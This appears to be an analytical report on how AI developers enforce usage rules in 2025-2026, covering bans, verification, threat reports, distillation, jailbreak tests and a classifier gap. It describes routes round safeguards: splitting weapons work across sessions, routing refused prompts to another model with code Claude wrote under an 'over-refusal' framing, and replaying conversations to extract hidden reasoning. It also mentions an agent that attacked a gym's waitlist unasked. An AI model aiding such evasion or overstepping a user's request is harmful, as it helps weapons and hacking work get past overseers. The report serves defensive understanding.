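Anthropic is more open about its reports of child abuse. It sent 15,079 reports to NCMEC, the American clearing house for such cases, in the first half of 2026. Most came from comparing uploaded files with digital fingerprints of known images, which leaves little to interpretation. Assessing threats of violence takes much more judgement, so figures on how many threats a company reported and how many the police pursued would be even more useful. O'Leary promised Canada transparency about OpenAI's reports.

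### What a ban can and cannot do

Banning an account is easy for a developer, but the ban's effect depends on whether the developer recognises the person if they return. It can check new accounts against banned ones for the same phone number, payment card, device or internet address, or a similar pattern of requests. All of these clues have weaknesses, since a careful person can get a new number and card, and a family, school or office may share an internet address. Relying too heavily on shared addresses means banning people who merely live with an offender, while requiring several matches means missing someone like Van Rootselaar.

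Anthropic's *Usage Policy* prohibits a banned person from opening a new account or using someone else's, and prohibits anyone from lending them one. This gives Anthropic grounds to act against the lender, but it still has to detect that a different person is using the account.

Anthropic's *Safeguards warnings and appeals* lists creating an account from an unsupported location as a reason for a ban, alongside breaches of the usage policy and the terms of service. Users can defeat this check with software that disguises their location. In October 2026, Anthropic clarified that it also excludes certain companies owned or controlled by people or firms in unsupported regions, wherever the companies' staff work. This rule is harder to evade with software, but compliance is also harder to verify, because an internet address doesn't reveal who owns a company. Anthropic also forbids unauthorised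 resale of access, because it can't see who a reseller's customers are.

The safeguards can also affect whole organisations. The law firm Marks & Clerk warns in *Be Nice To Claude* (2026) that a business that builds a chatbot on Claude may have to answer for what its customers type. A user's post, *Anthropic bans can hit teams APIs and billing separately*, describes entire organisations losing access, sometimes without warning. OpenAI's safety identifiers, introduced with GPT-5, address this problem by distinguishing between the people who share a company's account.

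A banned user can log in to the closed account and submit an appeal. Four editions of Anthropic's transparency page show how often this happens: *Platform Security* (2025), *System Trust and Reporting* (2025), and the January 2026 and July 2026 versions of *System Trust and Reporting*. The appeal figures for the second half of 2025 come from the user's post, which quotes the January 2026 version.

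| Period | Accounts banned | Appeals | Successful appeals | Share of appeals that succeeded |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| July–December 2024 | 1.1 million | 36,000 | 1,500 | 4% |
| January–June 2025 | 690,000 | 35,000 | about 1,000 | 3% |
| July–December 2025 | 1.45 million | 52,000 | 1,700 | 3% |
| January–June 2026 | 11.4 million | 398,000 | 42,000 | 11% |

Anthropic's bans rose almost eightfold in six months. The company doesn't break them down by reason, so the increase could reflect more misuse, better detection, stricter enforcement of region limits or more automated sign-ups. A person who opens 1,000 fake accounts would add 1,000 bans. The total is therefore a poor measure of how many dangerous people Anthropic has stopped, and it doesn't show how many of them came back.

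The appeals give only a rough estimate of how many bans were mistaken. If every wrongly banned user had appealed and won, the error rate for early 2026 would be about 0.4%. If the users who never appealed had been innocent as often as those who did, it would be 11%, or 1.2 million accounts. The true rate is probably between the two, since innocent people have more reason to appeal but many won't bother. The share of appeals that succeeded rose from 3% to 11%. This suggests that as Anthropic banned more accounts, a larger share of its bans were mistaken, although more generous reviewing could also explain the rise.

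### From banning users to admitting them

Bans do little against false cover stories, such as GTG-1002's claim to be testing security. A classifier can rate how plausible a story sounds but can't verify it. A person reviewing an application can ask for details of the applicant's employer, client or contract.

Developers have therefore begun to ask who the user is before deciding what a model may do. Anthropic runs a Cyber Verification Program and a Life Sciences Verification Program, each with its own criteria, through which security specialists and biologists can apply for access with adjusted safeguards. No user may hack a system without its owner's permission, but research on one's own systems, or with the owner's authorisation, is allowed. Verification only changes how much Claude's automatic filters interfere with permitted work.

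The approach can also apply to whole models. Anthropic relies on its classifiers to stop attackers from misusing Fable, the public version of Mythos, but it has to rely more on its choice of customers for Mythos itself. OpenAI made a finer distinction with Astra, which refuses more cyber requests from accounts that the company considers risky. Google released Gemini 2.5 Deep Think to paying subscribers, which was a much weaker check because a subscription is little evidence of what someone intends to do.

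Each of the three kinds of check has a different weakness. A rating based on past behaviour requires no documents, but a patient attacker can behave well for months, and a new customer has no history. An application can provide facts from outside the chat, but people forge them. OpenAI caught fraudulent job applicants using ChatGPT to write false CVs, and people could forge applications to a verification programme in the same way. A verified account is also more valuable to a thief than an ordinary one, so the developer still has to monitor how it is used.

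Verification also puts some legitimate users at a disadvantage. A security researcher at a bank can easily show who employs them, but a student, a hobbyist who finds flaws for rewards, or a volunteer who protects a small charity may have nothing comparable to show. People in unsupported regions can't apply at all. If attackers can use stolen accounts or other models while these people face the strict version, the defenders with the least money will be worst off. Better-funded customers have more leeway, and Anthropic can even agree different limits on use with some government customers if it judges the safeguards in the contract adequate.

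### The October 2026 usage policy

Anthropic announced new rules on 8 October 2026, to take effect on 12 November. Its *2026 Usage Policy update* explains that some changes drew on the previous year's misuse in influence operations, weapons development and surveillance, which its investigators had documented in their September report, while others had different origins. Business Today's *Anthropic tightens Claude AI rules on model abuse, elections, weapons and surveillance* summarises many of the changes, and The Insider's *Anthropic запретила грубое общение с ИИ Claude* gives the company's reason for the new weapons rule.

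| Subject | What changed | Origin |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Deceptive campaigns | One section on fake accounts, false news sites and the tools behind them, whether political or commercial | Investigators found state media, propaganda offices and firms using Claude for such work |
| Weapons | The ban now names guidance and control software and the arming of drones | Users had repeatedly tried to develop such software |
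| Surveillance | Users may not build or improve tools for tracking people without consent | Investigators' findings on surveillance |
| Elections | Campaigns may tailor messages to voters, as long as they don't deceive them or misuse their data | Anthropic's regular revision of its political rules |
| Machines that could injure people | A qualified person must be able to watch the machine and stop it | Claude's growing ability to act independently |
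| Cruelty to Claude | No sustained, needless abuse of the model | Not a response to harm against people; Anthropic is unsure whether models have moral status |

The last rule got most of the press coverage, though Anthropic will enforce it mainly by letting Claude end the conversation. The first three are better evidence that investigators influence the company. The investigators' influence was modest, since Anthropic says most of the update clarifies existing rules. For example, Anthropic had already banned networks of fake accounts under four headings.

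Clearer wording can still help. A reviewer who finds a marketing firm selling fake grassroots campaigns no longer has to decide whether this is fraud, disinformation or election interference. The new section also covers creating networks of supposedly independent websites so that search engines and AI systems repeat their claims, a tactic that an older rule about posts and followers could easily miss.

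The policy makes users responsible for what their AI agents do through tools and connected systems. Read literally, it would make the man in Melbourne responsible for his assistant's attack on the gym's waitlist, although he had only asked whether he could move up. The rule gives people a reason to supervise their agents, but it treats an agent's misaligned action as the user's misuse.

The rules on surveillance also forbid customers to use Claude to suggest whom the police should investigate or arrest. Anthropic's own monitoring did something similar in Florida a few weeks earlier, when software picked out a woman's private messages and an employee passed them on, although in that case a person made the decision and the threat was to people's lives. The rule applies to Anthropic's users, while the company relies on the much broader standard in its privacy policy for its own reports to the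 police.

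## 2026: threat reports widen to weapons, surveillance and model copying

Anthropic's October rules on weapons, surveillance and deceptive campaigns drew on a report its investigators published a month earlier. Until 2026, the three developers' threat reports had mostly covered hacking, influence operations and fraud. In 2026 they also covered missile software, national phone surveillance, risky biological research and rival companies that copied a model using its answers. The formats also changed, as Anthropic published a statistical study in June and a very long collection of cases in September, while OpenAI moved from collections towards reports on one or two operations.

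### 832 banned accounts

A collection of cases can't show what ordinary misuse looks like, because investigators pick the most striking ones. Guru, Moix and Klein (2026), in *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats*, instead counted what hundreds of Anthropic's banned users had done. They worked in four steps:

1. They took accounts that Anthropic had banned for breaking its cyber rules between March 2025 and March 2026. Automated safeguards had found some and investigators had found others. The team kept only the 832 accounts whose activity it knew in enough detail to classify.
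2. They summarised what each account had done and extracted the techniques from the summary.
3. They matched each technique to MITRE ATT&CK, a catalogue that gives a code to every known method of attack and sorts the methods under 14 tactics, such as gaining access or stealing data. This produced 13,873 observations.
4. They gave each account a risk score from 0 to 100. The score adds up how threatening the user seemed, how much the model contributed, and how much harm the user did or could have done.

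Security teams more often multiply such factors, since an attack fails if one is missing. Guru and colleagues added the factors because they wanted to know which users deserved attention. For example, a user who has written working malware but has no known victim might score 20, 25 and 0 on the three parts (invented numbers). Adding the scores gives 45, which keeps the case visible, while multiplying them gives zero.

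| What users did with Claude's help | Share of accounts |
| --- | --- |
| Any method of avoiding detection | 84.4% |
| Developing tools, mostly malware | 69% |
| Disguising files or code | 64.7% |
| Collecting data from a victim's computer | 55.9% |
| Weakening a victim's defences | 54.9% |
| Moving between computers inside a victim's network | 6.5% |

Most of these people used Claude to prepare an attack. Only 54 used it to find their way around a network they had already entered, and they averaged 56.4 on the risk score, compared with 46.8 for the whole sample. That gap is partly built into the score, because someone already inside a network can do more harm and probably gets more help from the model.

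### Skill mattered less than expected

The study found that technical skill was a poor guide to the other parts of a user's risk score. Guru and colleagues removed skill from the score and compared it with the remainder. The correlation was only 0.28, so differences in skill accounted for about 8% of the variation in the rest of the score. The number of techniques a person used was an equally poor guide to risk. GTG-1002, the group behind the 2025 espionage campaign, received the maximum score of 100 with 30 techniques, and several low-risk users had more than 30.

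Guru and colleagues conclude that *orchestration* separates the most dangerous users from the rest, by which they mean building software that lets a model carry out one stage of an attack after another without waiting for instructions. This is plausible, but the evidence is weaker than the evidence on skill. MITRE's catalogue has no code for orchestration, so they couldn't count how many low-risk users had also built such software. Their main evidence is GTG-1002. Anthropic has since begun discussing additions to the catalogue with MITRE.

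The sample also limits both findings because it contains only people Anthropic caught. It misses skilled attackers who hide well, and the skilled attackers it includes may be the careless ones, which could make skill look less important than it is. The requirement for enough detail probably favours long, busy accounts over people who asked for one piece of code and left.

The same problem affects comparisons over time. The share of accounts with at least a medium risk score rose from 33.5% in the first half of the period to 56.1% in the second. Users also shifted somewhat from writing malware towards work inside victims' networks, such as listing accounts. But Anthropic's classifiers helped produce the risk scores, and automated safeguards helped choose the accounts. Better detection may therefore explain part of the rise, as Guru and colleagues acknowledge. Running one unchanged classifier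 over records from both halves would help separate a real increase in risk from better detection.

### Seven kinds of harm

Anthropic's September report covers activity that the company stopped between December 2025 and August 2026. Anthropic chose the most notable and novel cases and warns that they aren't typical. The table gives one example from each area and a factor that limited what Anthropic could learn or prevent.

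| Area | Example | Limit |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Hacking | A suspected affiliate of the criminal group ShinyHunters searched 1.8 million Android apps for passwords and keys left in the code | Some affiliates used AI access keys stolen from victims, so their requests seemed to come from a real customer |
| Influence operations | A French advertising agency ran about 70 fake news sites and published at least 8,913 articles | Anthropic couldn't confirm who had paid for them |
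| Surveillance | A consultant built a system for Mali's intelligence service to monitor about 25 million SIM cards | The system runs on local models, so the ban didn't switch it off |
| Conventional weapons | Freelancers in Russia wrote software for attack drones that could choose a person as a target without human approval | Anthropic couldn't verify their claims of state funding |
| Biology | A researcher redesigned toxins by computer for a national programme | The researcher told Claude to keep the toxin's identity vague in progress reports |
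| Fraud | A Chinese app studio used more than 4,700 AI personas to chat with at least 25,000 dating-app users in two weeks | Each chat looked like ordinary role-play |
| Illicit distillation | Operators linked to Alibaba collected more than 151 million exchanges with Claude in three months | They switched to other accounts after a ban |

In most of the September report's hacking cases, AI agents carried out or directed much of the attack. The June study found that few users went that far, but the results are compatible because the study covers a broad group of banned users and the September report describes the worst of them.

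Anthropic also published more technical evidence than it had for GTG-1002, when it drew heavy criticism for the lack of indicators of compromise. The report names malware and lists IP addresses and domains for several groups. A match in a victim's records would confirm that the attackers existed but wouldn't show what Claude did for them.

Only one of the cases, an attempt at distillation, involved Anthropic's Fable or Mythos models. That is encouraging, but Fable had been public for less than three months when the period ended, and an attacker who found it too restrictive could use an older Claude model instead.

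### A spy group, a rocket and a virus

GTG-20006, the group that Anthropic links to Russian espionage, used AI to extend a familiar operation. Besides breaking into email accounts, it compromised at least three companies that run Wi-Fi for hotels, redirected guests' traffic to its own servers and tried to trick the guests into installing malware. It was especially interested in Ukrainian officials and drone makers. It stole the complete software kit for a vision system from one drone company and spent several days taking it apart.

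Microsoft independently described the hotel method in July 2026, which provides some outside evidence for this case. But readers can learn little about Anthropic's safeguards from the case, because Anthropic doesn't explain what first drew its attention to the group or name any request that Claude refused. It says only in general terms that it strengthened its safeguards after each hacking case.

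GTG-87001 was a group in northern Yemen working on a guided rocket, a ballistic missile with a planned range of more than 2,000 km, and a family of missiles that included a hypersonic version. It already had hardware and expertise, and used Claude Code in place of software engineers to write the programs that steer and stabilise a vehicle in flight. One copy of Claude wrote code, another did research and a third reviewed the code.

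Anthropic found the group while investigating suspected weapons development. Its safeguards had blocked many of the group's requests but not all, because the group hid the software's purpose and divided the work among many sessions. The group test-fired a rocket, apparently without success, and within hours asked Claude what had gone wrong. Anthropic has no evidence that the group produced a working weapon.

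Anthropic's records included the engineers' reaction on the day of the test, whereas governments and United Nations panels usually reconstruct weapons programmes from recovered parts and public sources, often long afterwards. The ban also came after the group had built simulation tools that worked without Claude. Anthropic later introduced classifiers for weapons development and high-yield explosives.

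The biological case involved a request for help with a grant application, which a classifier blocked in May 2026. The proposed project aimed to make the chikungunya virus, which mosquitoes carry, spread more easily and evade immunity. Such research can help with vaccines, but it can also make a virus more dangerous. The classifier blocked every exchange connected with the request, but Anthropic investigated further because the work was to take place at a military institute.

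Investigators found that the request had come through a platform serving dozens of life scientists in countries where Anthropic doesn't offer Claude. The platform disguised its location and used a service with zero data retention, which hid what its customers asked. Its developers also used a competitor's model for prompts that Claude would refuse. Claude wrote much of the code that redirected these prompts, after the developers presented the task as a way to reduce excessive refusals.

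Anthropic banned the accounts, but the operator returned within days. The virus research also continued, and Claude helped edit its results, which now described the changes to the virus as a loss of function. The classifier had detected the work when it was described openly but missed related work described differently.

Anthropic doesn't claim that the scientists in its five biological cases meant any harm. When it reviewed 30 days of activity linked to institutions in hostile states, it found about 35 research projects, most of them ordinary civilian science. In the two cases that involved venoms and toxins, its classifier let most of the work through by design, because the classifier is meant to stop novices from making known weapons. The same research can lead to a painkiller or a paralysing agent, and a classifier can't determine what the researcher intends.

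Anthropic concludes that it can safely offer advanced biological abilities only by verifying users, and that it also needs to retain some data. The chikungunya case supports this, because who was asking and where the work would happen mattered more than the text of the request. The conclusion suited the company, which was defending its unpopular data policy that summer, but the evidence is specific enough to take seriously.

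### Flaws nobody knew about

In May, Google reported a zero-day exploit that it believed an attacker had developed with AI. Anthropic's September report described two more attackers who had used AI to look for unknown flaws.

GTG-10007 was a group of Chinese-speaking hackers that included two undergraduates. They set up AI agents to take apart the software of security products, suggest possible flaws, write attacks and test them on copies in a lab. One of these automated processes produced more than a dozen possible zero-days in a month. Suspected flaws are often useless to an attacker, but the group confirmed several previously unknown flaws in a major security product in its own tests.

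The other was a French-speaking activist who attacked political parties and media organisations in Europe. The activist used Claude to develop an attack on a previously undocumented flaw in WordPress, the website software, and took over at least four sites with it.

Anthropic could read the session in which the activist and Claude wrote and corrected the exploit for the WordPress attack. The session is good evidence that AI helped, but it doesn't show whether the activist could have managed alone. Given both Google's and Anthropic's findings, it is fairly safe to say that attackers were using AI to develop new exploits by mid-2026.

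Anthropic considers this a smaller danger than the general increase in speed. Most of the attacks in its report relied on stolen passwords, phishing and known flaws. In one of them, hackers went from a single stolen key to full control of a company's cloud systems in about three hours.

### OpenAI's reports become narrower

OpenAI published its first threat report of the year, a collection of seven cases, on 25 February. The most elaborate fraud was a fake dating agency, very probably run from Cambodia, that advertised to young Indonesian men interested in golf and yachts. A chatbot posing as a receptionist passed them on to human scammers, who used ChatGPT to write messages demanding ever larger payments. The scammers also used it to produce daily reports with a "kill" value for each victim, the amount they hoped to take at the end.

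OpenAI estimates that the operation probably defrauded hundreds of people a month, but warns that the estimate relies mainly on what the scammers typed, which it couldn't verify. It had better evidence about the role of AI in an influence operation linked to Russia. Some posts ChatGPT wrote received tens of thousands of views, while others from the same batch received almost none. The popularity of the account that posted them seems to have mattered more than who or what wrote them.

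The February report also covers a user linked to Chinese law enforcement who asked ChatGPT to plan a campaign against Japan's prime minister. The model refused. The user later asked it to edit status reports suggesting that the campaign had gone ahead without OpenAI's models.

OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (June 2026) describes two groups of accounts, both probably Chinese. One posted that data centres were raising Americans' electricity bills. The other criticised American tariffs and was connected to accounts on X that falsely claimed hackers had stolen ChatGPT users' data. OpenAI put the activity in Category 1, the lowest on the Breakout Scale.

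This report raises the clearest questions about OpenAI's motives. The activity reached almost nobody, but it targeted OpenAI and the data centres its business depends on. OpenAI might not have published a separate report on an operation of the same size with a different subject. The company acknowledges that the debate about data centres is legitimate and that the operators were exploiting real concerns, but a report linking criticism of data centres to China could still make honest critics look suspicious.

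OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026), published in August, is easier to check. It describes how people in Russia used ChatGPT to promote the International Burke Institute, a supposed community of experts based in Israel. OpenAI examined 36 articles on the institute's website and found that 34 were copied from elsewhere, some under the wrong author's name. A professor of food science, for instance, appeared as an expert on migration. The institute also published a "sovereignty index" that favoured Russia.

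Anyone can compare a copied article with the original. Fortune (2026) also contacted a woman listed as an author, who hadn't known that the site was using her name, and found that some listed experts had died before the institute existed. The institute insists that it is a legitimate think tank. OpenAI rated the operation at the lower end of Category 3 and said it couldn't determine how the people in Russia were related to several real people in Israel who may have represented the institute.

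### The first Category 5

On 8 October, OpenAI reported an operation it rated Category 5, higher than any in its earlier reports. People in Russia ran a fake research organisation in Latin America called the Social Research Center. According to CNA's *Russian fake think-tank with real employees exposed in 'most complex' influence operation*, local staff interviewed experts and wrote reports, apparently unaware of whom they were working for. Business Today's *OpenAI bans Russian and Iranian accounts over AI powered fake news campaigns* adds that the operators controlled the organisation through an invented woman named Mia Clark.

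The high rating came from an incident that began in Peru. The operators claimed to have posed as a regional education authority and persuaded schools to hold events about Ukraine featuring Stepan Bandera, a nationalist leader whose movement killed Poles and Jews during the Second World War. KIOS's *OpenAI caught Russians and Iranians using ChatGPT for influence campaigns* (2026) reports that a Peruvian news outlet covered one such event. A Polish news report about it then led a far-right member of the European Parliament to suggest banning Bandera supporters from entering the country.

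Evidence from outside ChatGPT supports this chain of events, which is important because the operators' own reports were unreliable. They claimed credit for events they hadn't caused and even asked ChatGPT to find incidents they could plausibly claim, so an investigator who believed their reports would have overestimated the operation's impact.

The rating is also weak evidence of AI's effect, because the operators mostly used ChatGPT to write reports to their superiors, and AI-generated material was a small part of their work. The deception in Peru depended on people who knew which historical figure would offend Poles. OpenAI's investigators benefited more from ChatGPT than the operators did, since the reports helped expose the operation.

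The same publication describes an Iranian operation that invented seven journalists. The Straits Times' *OpenAI says Iran, Russia influence ops busted* (2026) reports that about a dozen small and medium-sized outlets published or syndicated almost 100 of their articles, mostly on international affairs. OpenAI put this part of the operation in Category 4, but the operators' social media comments typically got only single-digit or double-digit views and likes.

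Most of Anthropic's nine influence cases also found little or no real audience, including a platform with about 1,000 fake accounts aimed at Malaysian voters. The one operation that Anthropic rated Category 4 broadcast daily on an established radio station in the Central African Republic. Evidence from both companies suggests that access to a trusted outlet helps an influence operation more than a large supply of generated text does.

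### Tips between competitors

Many of the operations used models from several developers, so each company saw only part of the activity. In the dating-app fraud, Claude held the conversations, another company's model suggested replies for paid human workers, and a third model made the pictures. Anthropic informed the other companies, which could then look for the same customer.

Some cases began with outside tips. OpenAI told Anthropic about people in Kenya who had returned to its service after a ban. Anthropic then found someone using Claude to write political posts in batches of 50, with instructions to make them look like ordinary people's spontaneous views. Researchers who study the Wagner Group, a Russian mercenary organisation, gave the tip that led investigators to the Central African radio operation.

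This kind of sharing makes it harder for a banned user to move to another provider, but it doesn't prevent misuse of models that people run on their own computers. It also depends on trust between companies that compete for the same customers, and outsiders rarely learn what the companies exchange or how quickly.

### How repeated prompts reveal copying

Illicit distillation became a major subject of the 2026 reports. In distillation, a developer trains a smaller model to imitate a stronger model's answers, often to make a cheaper version of its own product. Early in the year, Google and Anthropic both published reports about outsiders who distilled their models without permission.

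A single request made to copy a model usually looks harmless. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) gives the example of a request for Claude to act as an expert data analyst and explain its reasoning in full. The pattern appears only when tens of thousands of variations arrive from hundreds of accounts.

Suppose 400 accounts each send 50 requests a day, a normal number for a programmer, for a total of 20,000. If nearly all of these requests open with similar instructions and exercise the same narrow skill, the accounts are unlikely to belong to 400 independent customers, especially if they share payment cards and start and stop at the same times. Repetition alone isn't enough to show coordination, because an insurer that uses one template to process 20,000 claims also sends very similar requests. But the insurer has no reason to spread them over hundreds of accounts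 under false names.

Anthropic then tries to identify the company behind the accounts. It compares internet addresses and technical details of the requests, and sometimes asks other companies what they have seen. In one case, details of the requests matched the public profiles of senior staff at Moonshot, a Chinese AI company.

The February report counted more than 16 million exchanges through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts, or roughly 670 per account. An account of that size wouldn't stand out among heavy users. The September figures are much higher:

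| Company | Exchanges reported in February | Exchanges reported in September |
| --- | --- | --- |
| DeepSeek | over 150,000 | over 12.1 million in 14 days |
| Moonshot | over 3.4 million | over 23 million from May to July |
| MiniMax | over 13 million | no figure |
| Alibaba | not included | over 151 million from May to July |
| Zhipu | not included | over 3.4 million in 17 days |
| Xiaomi | not included | over 400,000 in 20 days |
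| SenseTime | not included | no figure |

The September figures add up to about 190 million exchanges, almost 12 times the February total. The two totals can't show how much copying grew, because the later report covers more companies and Anthropic had improved its detection. They also include exchanges that weren't material for training. Zhipu, for example, used Claude mostly to clean up reasoning it had already collected.

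Some exchanges came from people who didn't know they were using Claude. According to Anthropic, Moonshot secretly passed almost 300,000 of its own customers' requests to Claude over ten days, showed them Claude's answers and kept at least some of the exchanges for training. Anthropic says DeepSeek did something similar with selected users of programming tools. As a result, Anthropic received confidential material, including surveillance footage and passwords for a Russian government database, from people who had never agreed to deal with it. Anthropic is accusing competitors, and the main evidence is in its own records.

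### Protecting safeguards or protecting a product

The copiers particularly wanted Claude's reasoning, the steps it writes out before answering, because a model trained on it can improve at many tasks. Anthropic shows users only a summary of this reasoning, but Moonshot and DeepSeek found a way to recover the full version by replaying parts of old conversations in new ones. With Fable 5.1, Anthropic stopped new API accounts from editing earlier parts of a conversation, which is a common way to get Claude to reveal its reasoning. Anthropic also requires some suspicious users to verify their identity, and tries to ban whole organisations instead of one account at a time.

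Anthropic argues that copying is a safety risk because a copied model can have dangerous abilities without Claude's protections. The copy may learn to refuse some requests if the answers it is trained on include refusals, but it clearly can't inherit Claude's classifiers or account monitoring, which are separate from the model. Anthropic also reports that its own research found distillation could help a model gain dangerous biological or hacking abilities even when the copied exchanges contained little about those subjects. This would be a strong argument if outside researchers confirmed the finding.

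The commercial argument for fighting distillation is at least as obvious. The copiers mostly wanted skill in programming, reasoning and tool use, which Anthropic's customers also pay for. A rival that acquires these skills cheaply can charge less. Anthropic would have good reason to fight distillation even if every copied model were safe, so its efforts are weak evidence of how much it values safety. In its February report, Anthropic also uses the campaigns to argue for limits on chip exports to China, a policy that it already supported and that would hold back the same competitors.

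Zhipu's attempt to copy hacking skills shows how the two motives differ. It first tried Fable, but Anthropic's safeguards made the results worse, and Zhipu gave up. It then turned to the older Opus 4.6 and another American company's best model, because its staff thought they were less well protected. The safeguards were enough to protect Fable, but they did little to keep hacking skills out of an unprotected model, since Zhipu could try to copy them from other models. Anthropic's decision to share technical indicators with other AI developers is therefore better evidence of a safety motive than the defences around its own product, although the company also benefits when competitors share what they know.

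## How well the safeguards have worked

Anthropic says Zhipu stopped trying to copy hacking skills from Fable because Anthropic's safeguards spoiled the results. Few published cases show so directly that a safeguard changed what someone did, but this one relies on Anthropic's own account. Tests in which outsiders try to break the safeguards are better evidence, as are failures that a developer had no commercial reason to publish.

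### Every system broke, some after much longer

Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, has tested advanced models since November 2023. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, brings together its first two years of results. In *State of Jailbreaks*, Davies (2025) describes his team's part of this work, the search for universal jailbreaks.

His team succeeded against every system it tested, but the time or effort it needed varied enormously:

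| Comparison | Easier to break | Harder to break | Difference |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Harm area | Other harmful content: 10 minutes | Biological misuse: 5 hours | 30 times |
| Some models, six months apart | Earlier: 10 minutes | Later: 7 hours | 42 times |
| Availability | Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run | Closed models | 15 times |

The biological result suggests that the 2025 classifiers helped, since developers had focused them on biology. But the progress was narrow, because an expert could still get other harmful content in only about ten minutes. A British government announcement, *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*, reports a roughly 40-fold improvement between model generations and says that protection still varies across companies.

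More capable models were not necessarily harder to jailbreak. In Davies' data, scores on capability tests accounted for only about 10% of the differences in models' resistance to jailbreaks. He credits improvements in resistance to engineering work on the safeguards.

Seven hours is about one working day for a specialist. An amateur would probably need much longer, but once one person finds a universal jailbreak, they can share it with others. How much it helps attackers depends on how soon the developer finds and blocks it, so fixing jailbreaks quickly matters as well as having a classifier that is hard to break in the first place.

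In February 2026, the AI Security Institute announced an automated technique that produces universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems. Such automation makes the number of hours an expert needs to find a jailbreak a less useful measure of safety. But an automated search probably sends many more requests than a person would, which makes account monitoring more likely to detect it.

The tests also help developers directly. The AI Security Institute (AISI) says its joint work with OpenAI and Anthropic on biological safeguards revealed dozens of vulnerabilities, including new routes to universal jailbreaks. *Anthropic Risk Report* (thezvi, 2026), a commentary on a risk assessment that Anthropic published in August, concludes that AISI is much better at finding new jailbreaks than Anthropic's other channels are. Anthropic wants its own red-teamers to become better at this than all participants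 in its reward programmes combined. Until they do, a well-funded attacker may also find weaknesses that the company has missed.

AISI's figures have limits too. The companies cooperate voluntarily and could stop. The times also measure how long it takes to get answers out of a model, so they don't show whether the developer would have noticed an ordinary user trying the same thing and closed the account within those seven hours.

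### 133 million exchanges without a filter

Jailbreak tests only show how well safeguards work when they are switched on. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) disclosed that the company's biological classifiers had not run on one large part of its traffic for eleven months.

The traffic came from human feedback platforms, where paid contractors talk to Claude and rate its answers to help Anthropic train it. The Next Web reports that roughly 50,000 people had about 133 million exchanges there between May 2025, when Anthropic first deployed models with these classifiers, and April 2026. The internal setting mentioned earlier had disabled both blocking and logging for this traffic. It therefore produced no alerts, and reviewers who looked only at alerts would have seen nothing wrong.

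Anthropic had left outside vendors to vet contractors. It now admits that many vendors' checks could not have stopped even the less sophisticated attackers it worries about. Such an attacker could probably have got a job with a vendor, for example as a red-teamer. Most contractors could hold open-ended conversations with Claude, so they could have asked it about almost anything.

Anthropic then searched the old conversations:

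1. Claude Sonnet 5 read every message that people had sent during the period, with instructions to flag harmful biological content. It marked 1,197 transcripts as high risk.
2. Anthropic set aside 757 transcripts from its own teams, who used the same platforms.
3. It set aside another 378 from deliberate red-teaming exercises, which left 62.
4. Staff read all 62, plus 30 of the red-teaming transcripts chosen at random. They found no clearly concerning misuse, though a handful of conversations could have served either harmful or legitimate purposes.

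This result is fairly reassuring, and Anthropic could do the review only because it had kept the transcripts. But staff read only the conversations that Sonnet 5 had flagged, so the conclusion depends on how many harmful ones the model missed. Sonnet 5 also judged users' messages apparently without Claude's answers, and a well-disguised question can look harmless on its own.

The red-teaming transcripts are a more obvious weakness. Anthropic itself named a red-teaming job as a way for an attacker to get in, yet staff read only 30 of these 378 transcripts. If four of the 378 had contained real attempts to get help with a weapon, a random sample of 30 would have missed all four about 72% of the time.

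Anthropic considers it very unlikely that the gap raised the risk of an attack, partly because most of the conversations were short and an attacker would need help for weeks. In a commentary, thezvi objects that one good answer could be enough for someone who might be stuck on a single step. This objection is stronger for a trained biologist than for an amateur, who would get stuck repeatedly. The gap probably did no harm, but the review can't rule it out.

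The failure reflects more on Anthropic's discipline than on its classifiers. Anthropic's first *Risk Report* (2026), published in February while the gap was still open, rated the risk from known types of chemical and biological weapons as "very low but not negligible". It listed real-time classifiers among the protections and said that Anthropic manually vetted users exempt from them. At the time, tens of thousands of unvetted people were using Claude without those classifiers. Anthropic has since raised its rating for February to "low" and acknowledges that it had not considered the feedback platforms as a source of risk.

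Anthropic could have found the problem much sooner with a simple routine check: regularly sending a message that should trigger the classifier through every route to its models, and looking for missing alerts. OpenAI and Anthropic had both tested how well their classifiers recognised dangerous text, but even an excellent result on those tests doesn't show that the classifier is running on every route.

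Anthropic concluded that the discovery meant "an increased likelihood of other, similar issues unknown to us". Some evidence for this came in April 2026, when an outsider told the company that a few contractors had exploited a flaw to obtain an access key and were using models outside their assigned work. For about two weeks, the key also gave access to Mythos Preview, an early version of the powerful hacking model, with no blocking classifiers for biology. Anthropic found no sign that the contractors had taken the model or customers' data.

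The August report also describes a filter meant to keep certain transcripts out of Claude's training data. The filter was misconfigured, and nobody noticed for several generations of models. That mistake concerns alignment rather than misuse, but in both cases Anthropic relied on a protection without checking that it worked.

Anthropic deserves credit for publishing all this, which it says it did partly to get other developers to look for the same gaps. The Next Web found no comparable disclosure by a competitor. That doesn't show whether OpenAI and Google ran their safeguards more carefully or found similar failures and didn't disclose them. No outside party has fully checked Anthropic's account. The company's Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps oversee it, can request an external review of these reports but had not done so.

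### Misuse that nobody counts

A developer can't know what share of misuse its safeguards stop, because it doesn't know how much misuse there is in total. It can count the conversations it blocks and the accounts it bans, but not the harmful use it never notices.

Anthropic sent NCMEC 15,079 reports of child abuse material in the first half of 2026. Of these, 12,614 came from matching files with known images and 2,018 from a classifier that looks for new ones. Matching can't find an image that isn't yet in the database, and nobody knows how many new images the classifier missed. The total is also far below the more than 100,000 incidents that self-assessment reportedly linked to one customer in August. An incident isn't the same as a report, and the earlier count may not have included the customer's traffic. Still, the gap suggests that a total can depend heavily on where a company looks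 and what method it uses.

A developer can estimate the missing cases if it has two detectors that work independently. Suppose the first finds *A* harmful conversations, the second finds *B*, and *M* of these are the same conversations. The estimated total is

*N* = *A* · *B* / *M*

If the first detector finds 1,000 conversations, the second finds 800, and 600 appear on both lists, the estimated total is about 1,333. Together the detectors found 1,200, so they missed about 133. This method works only if the detectors' mistakes are unrelated. Cleverly disguised conversations may evade both, in which case the real number missed is higher than the estimate.

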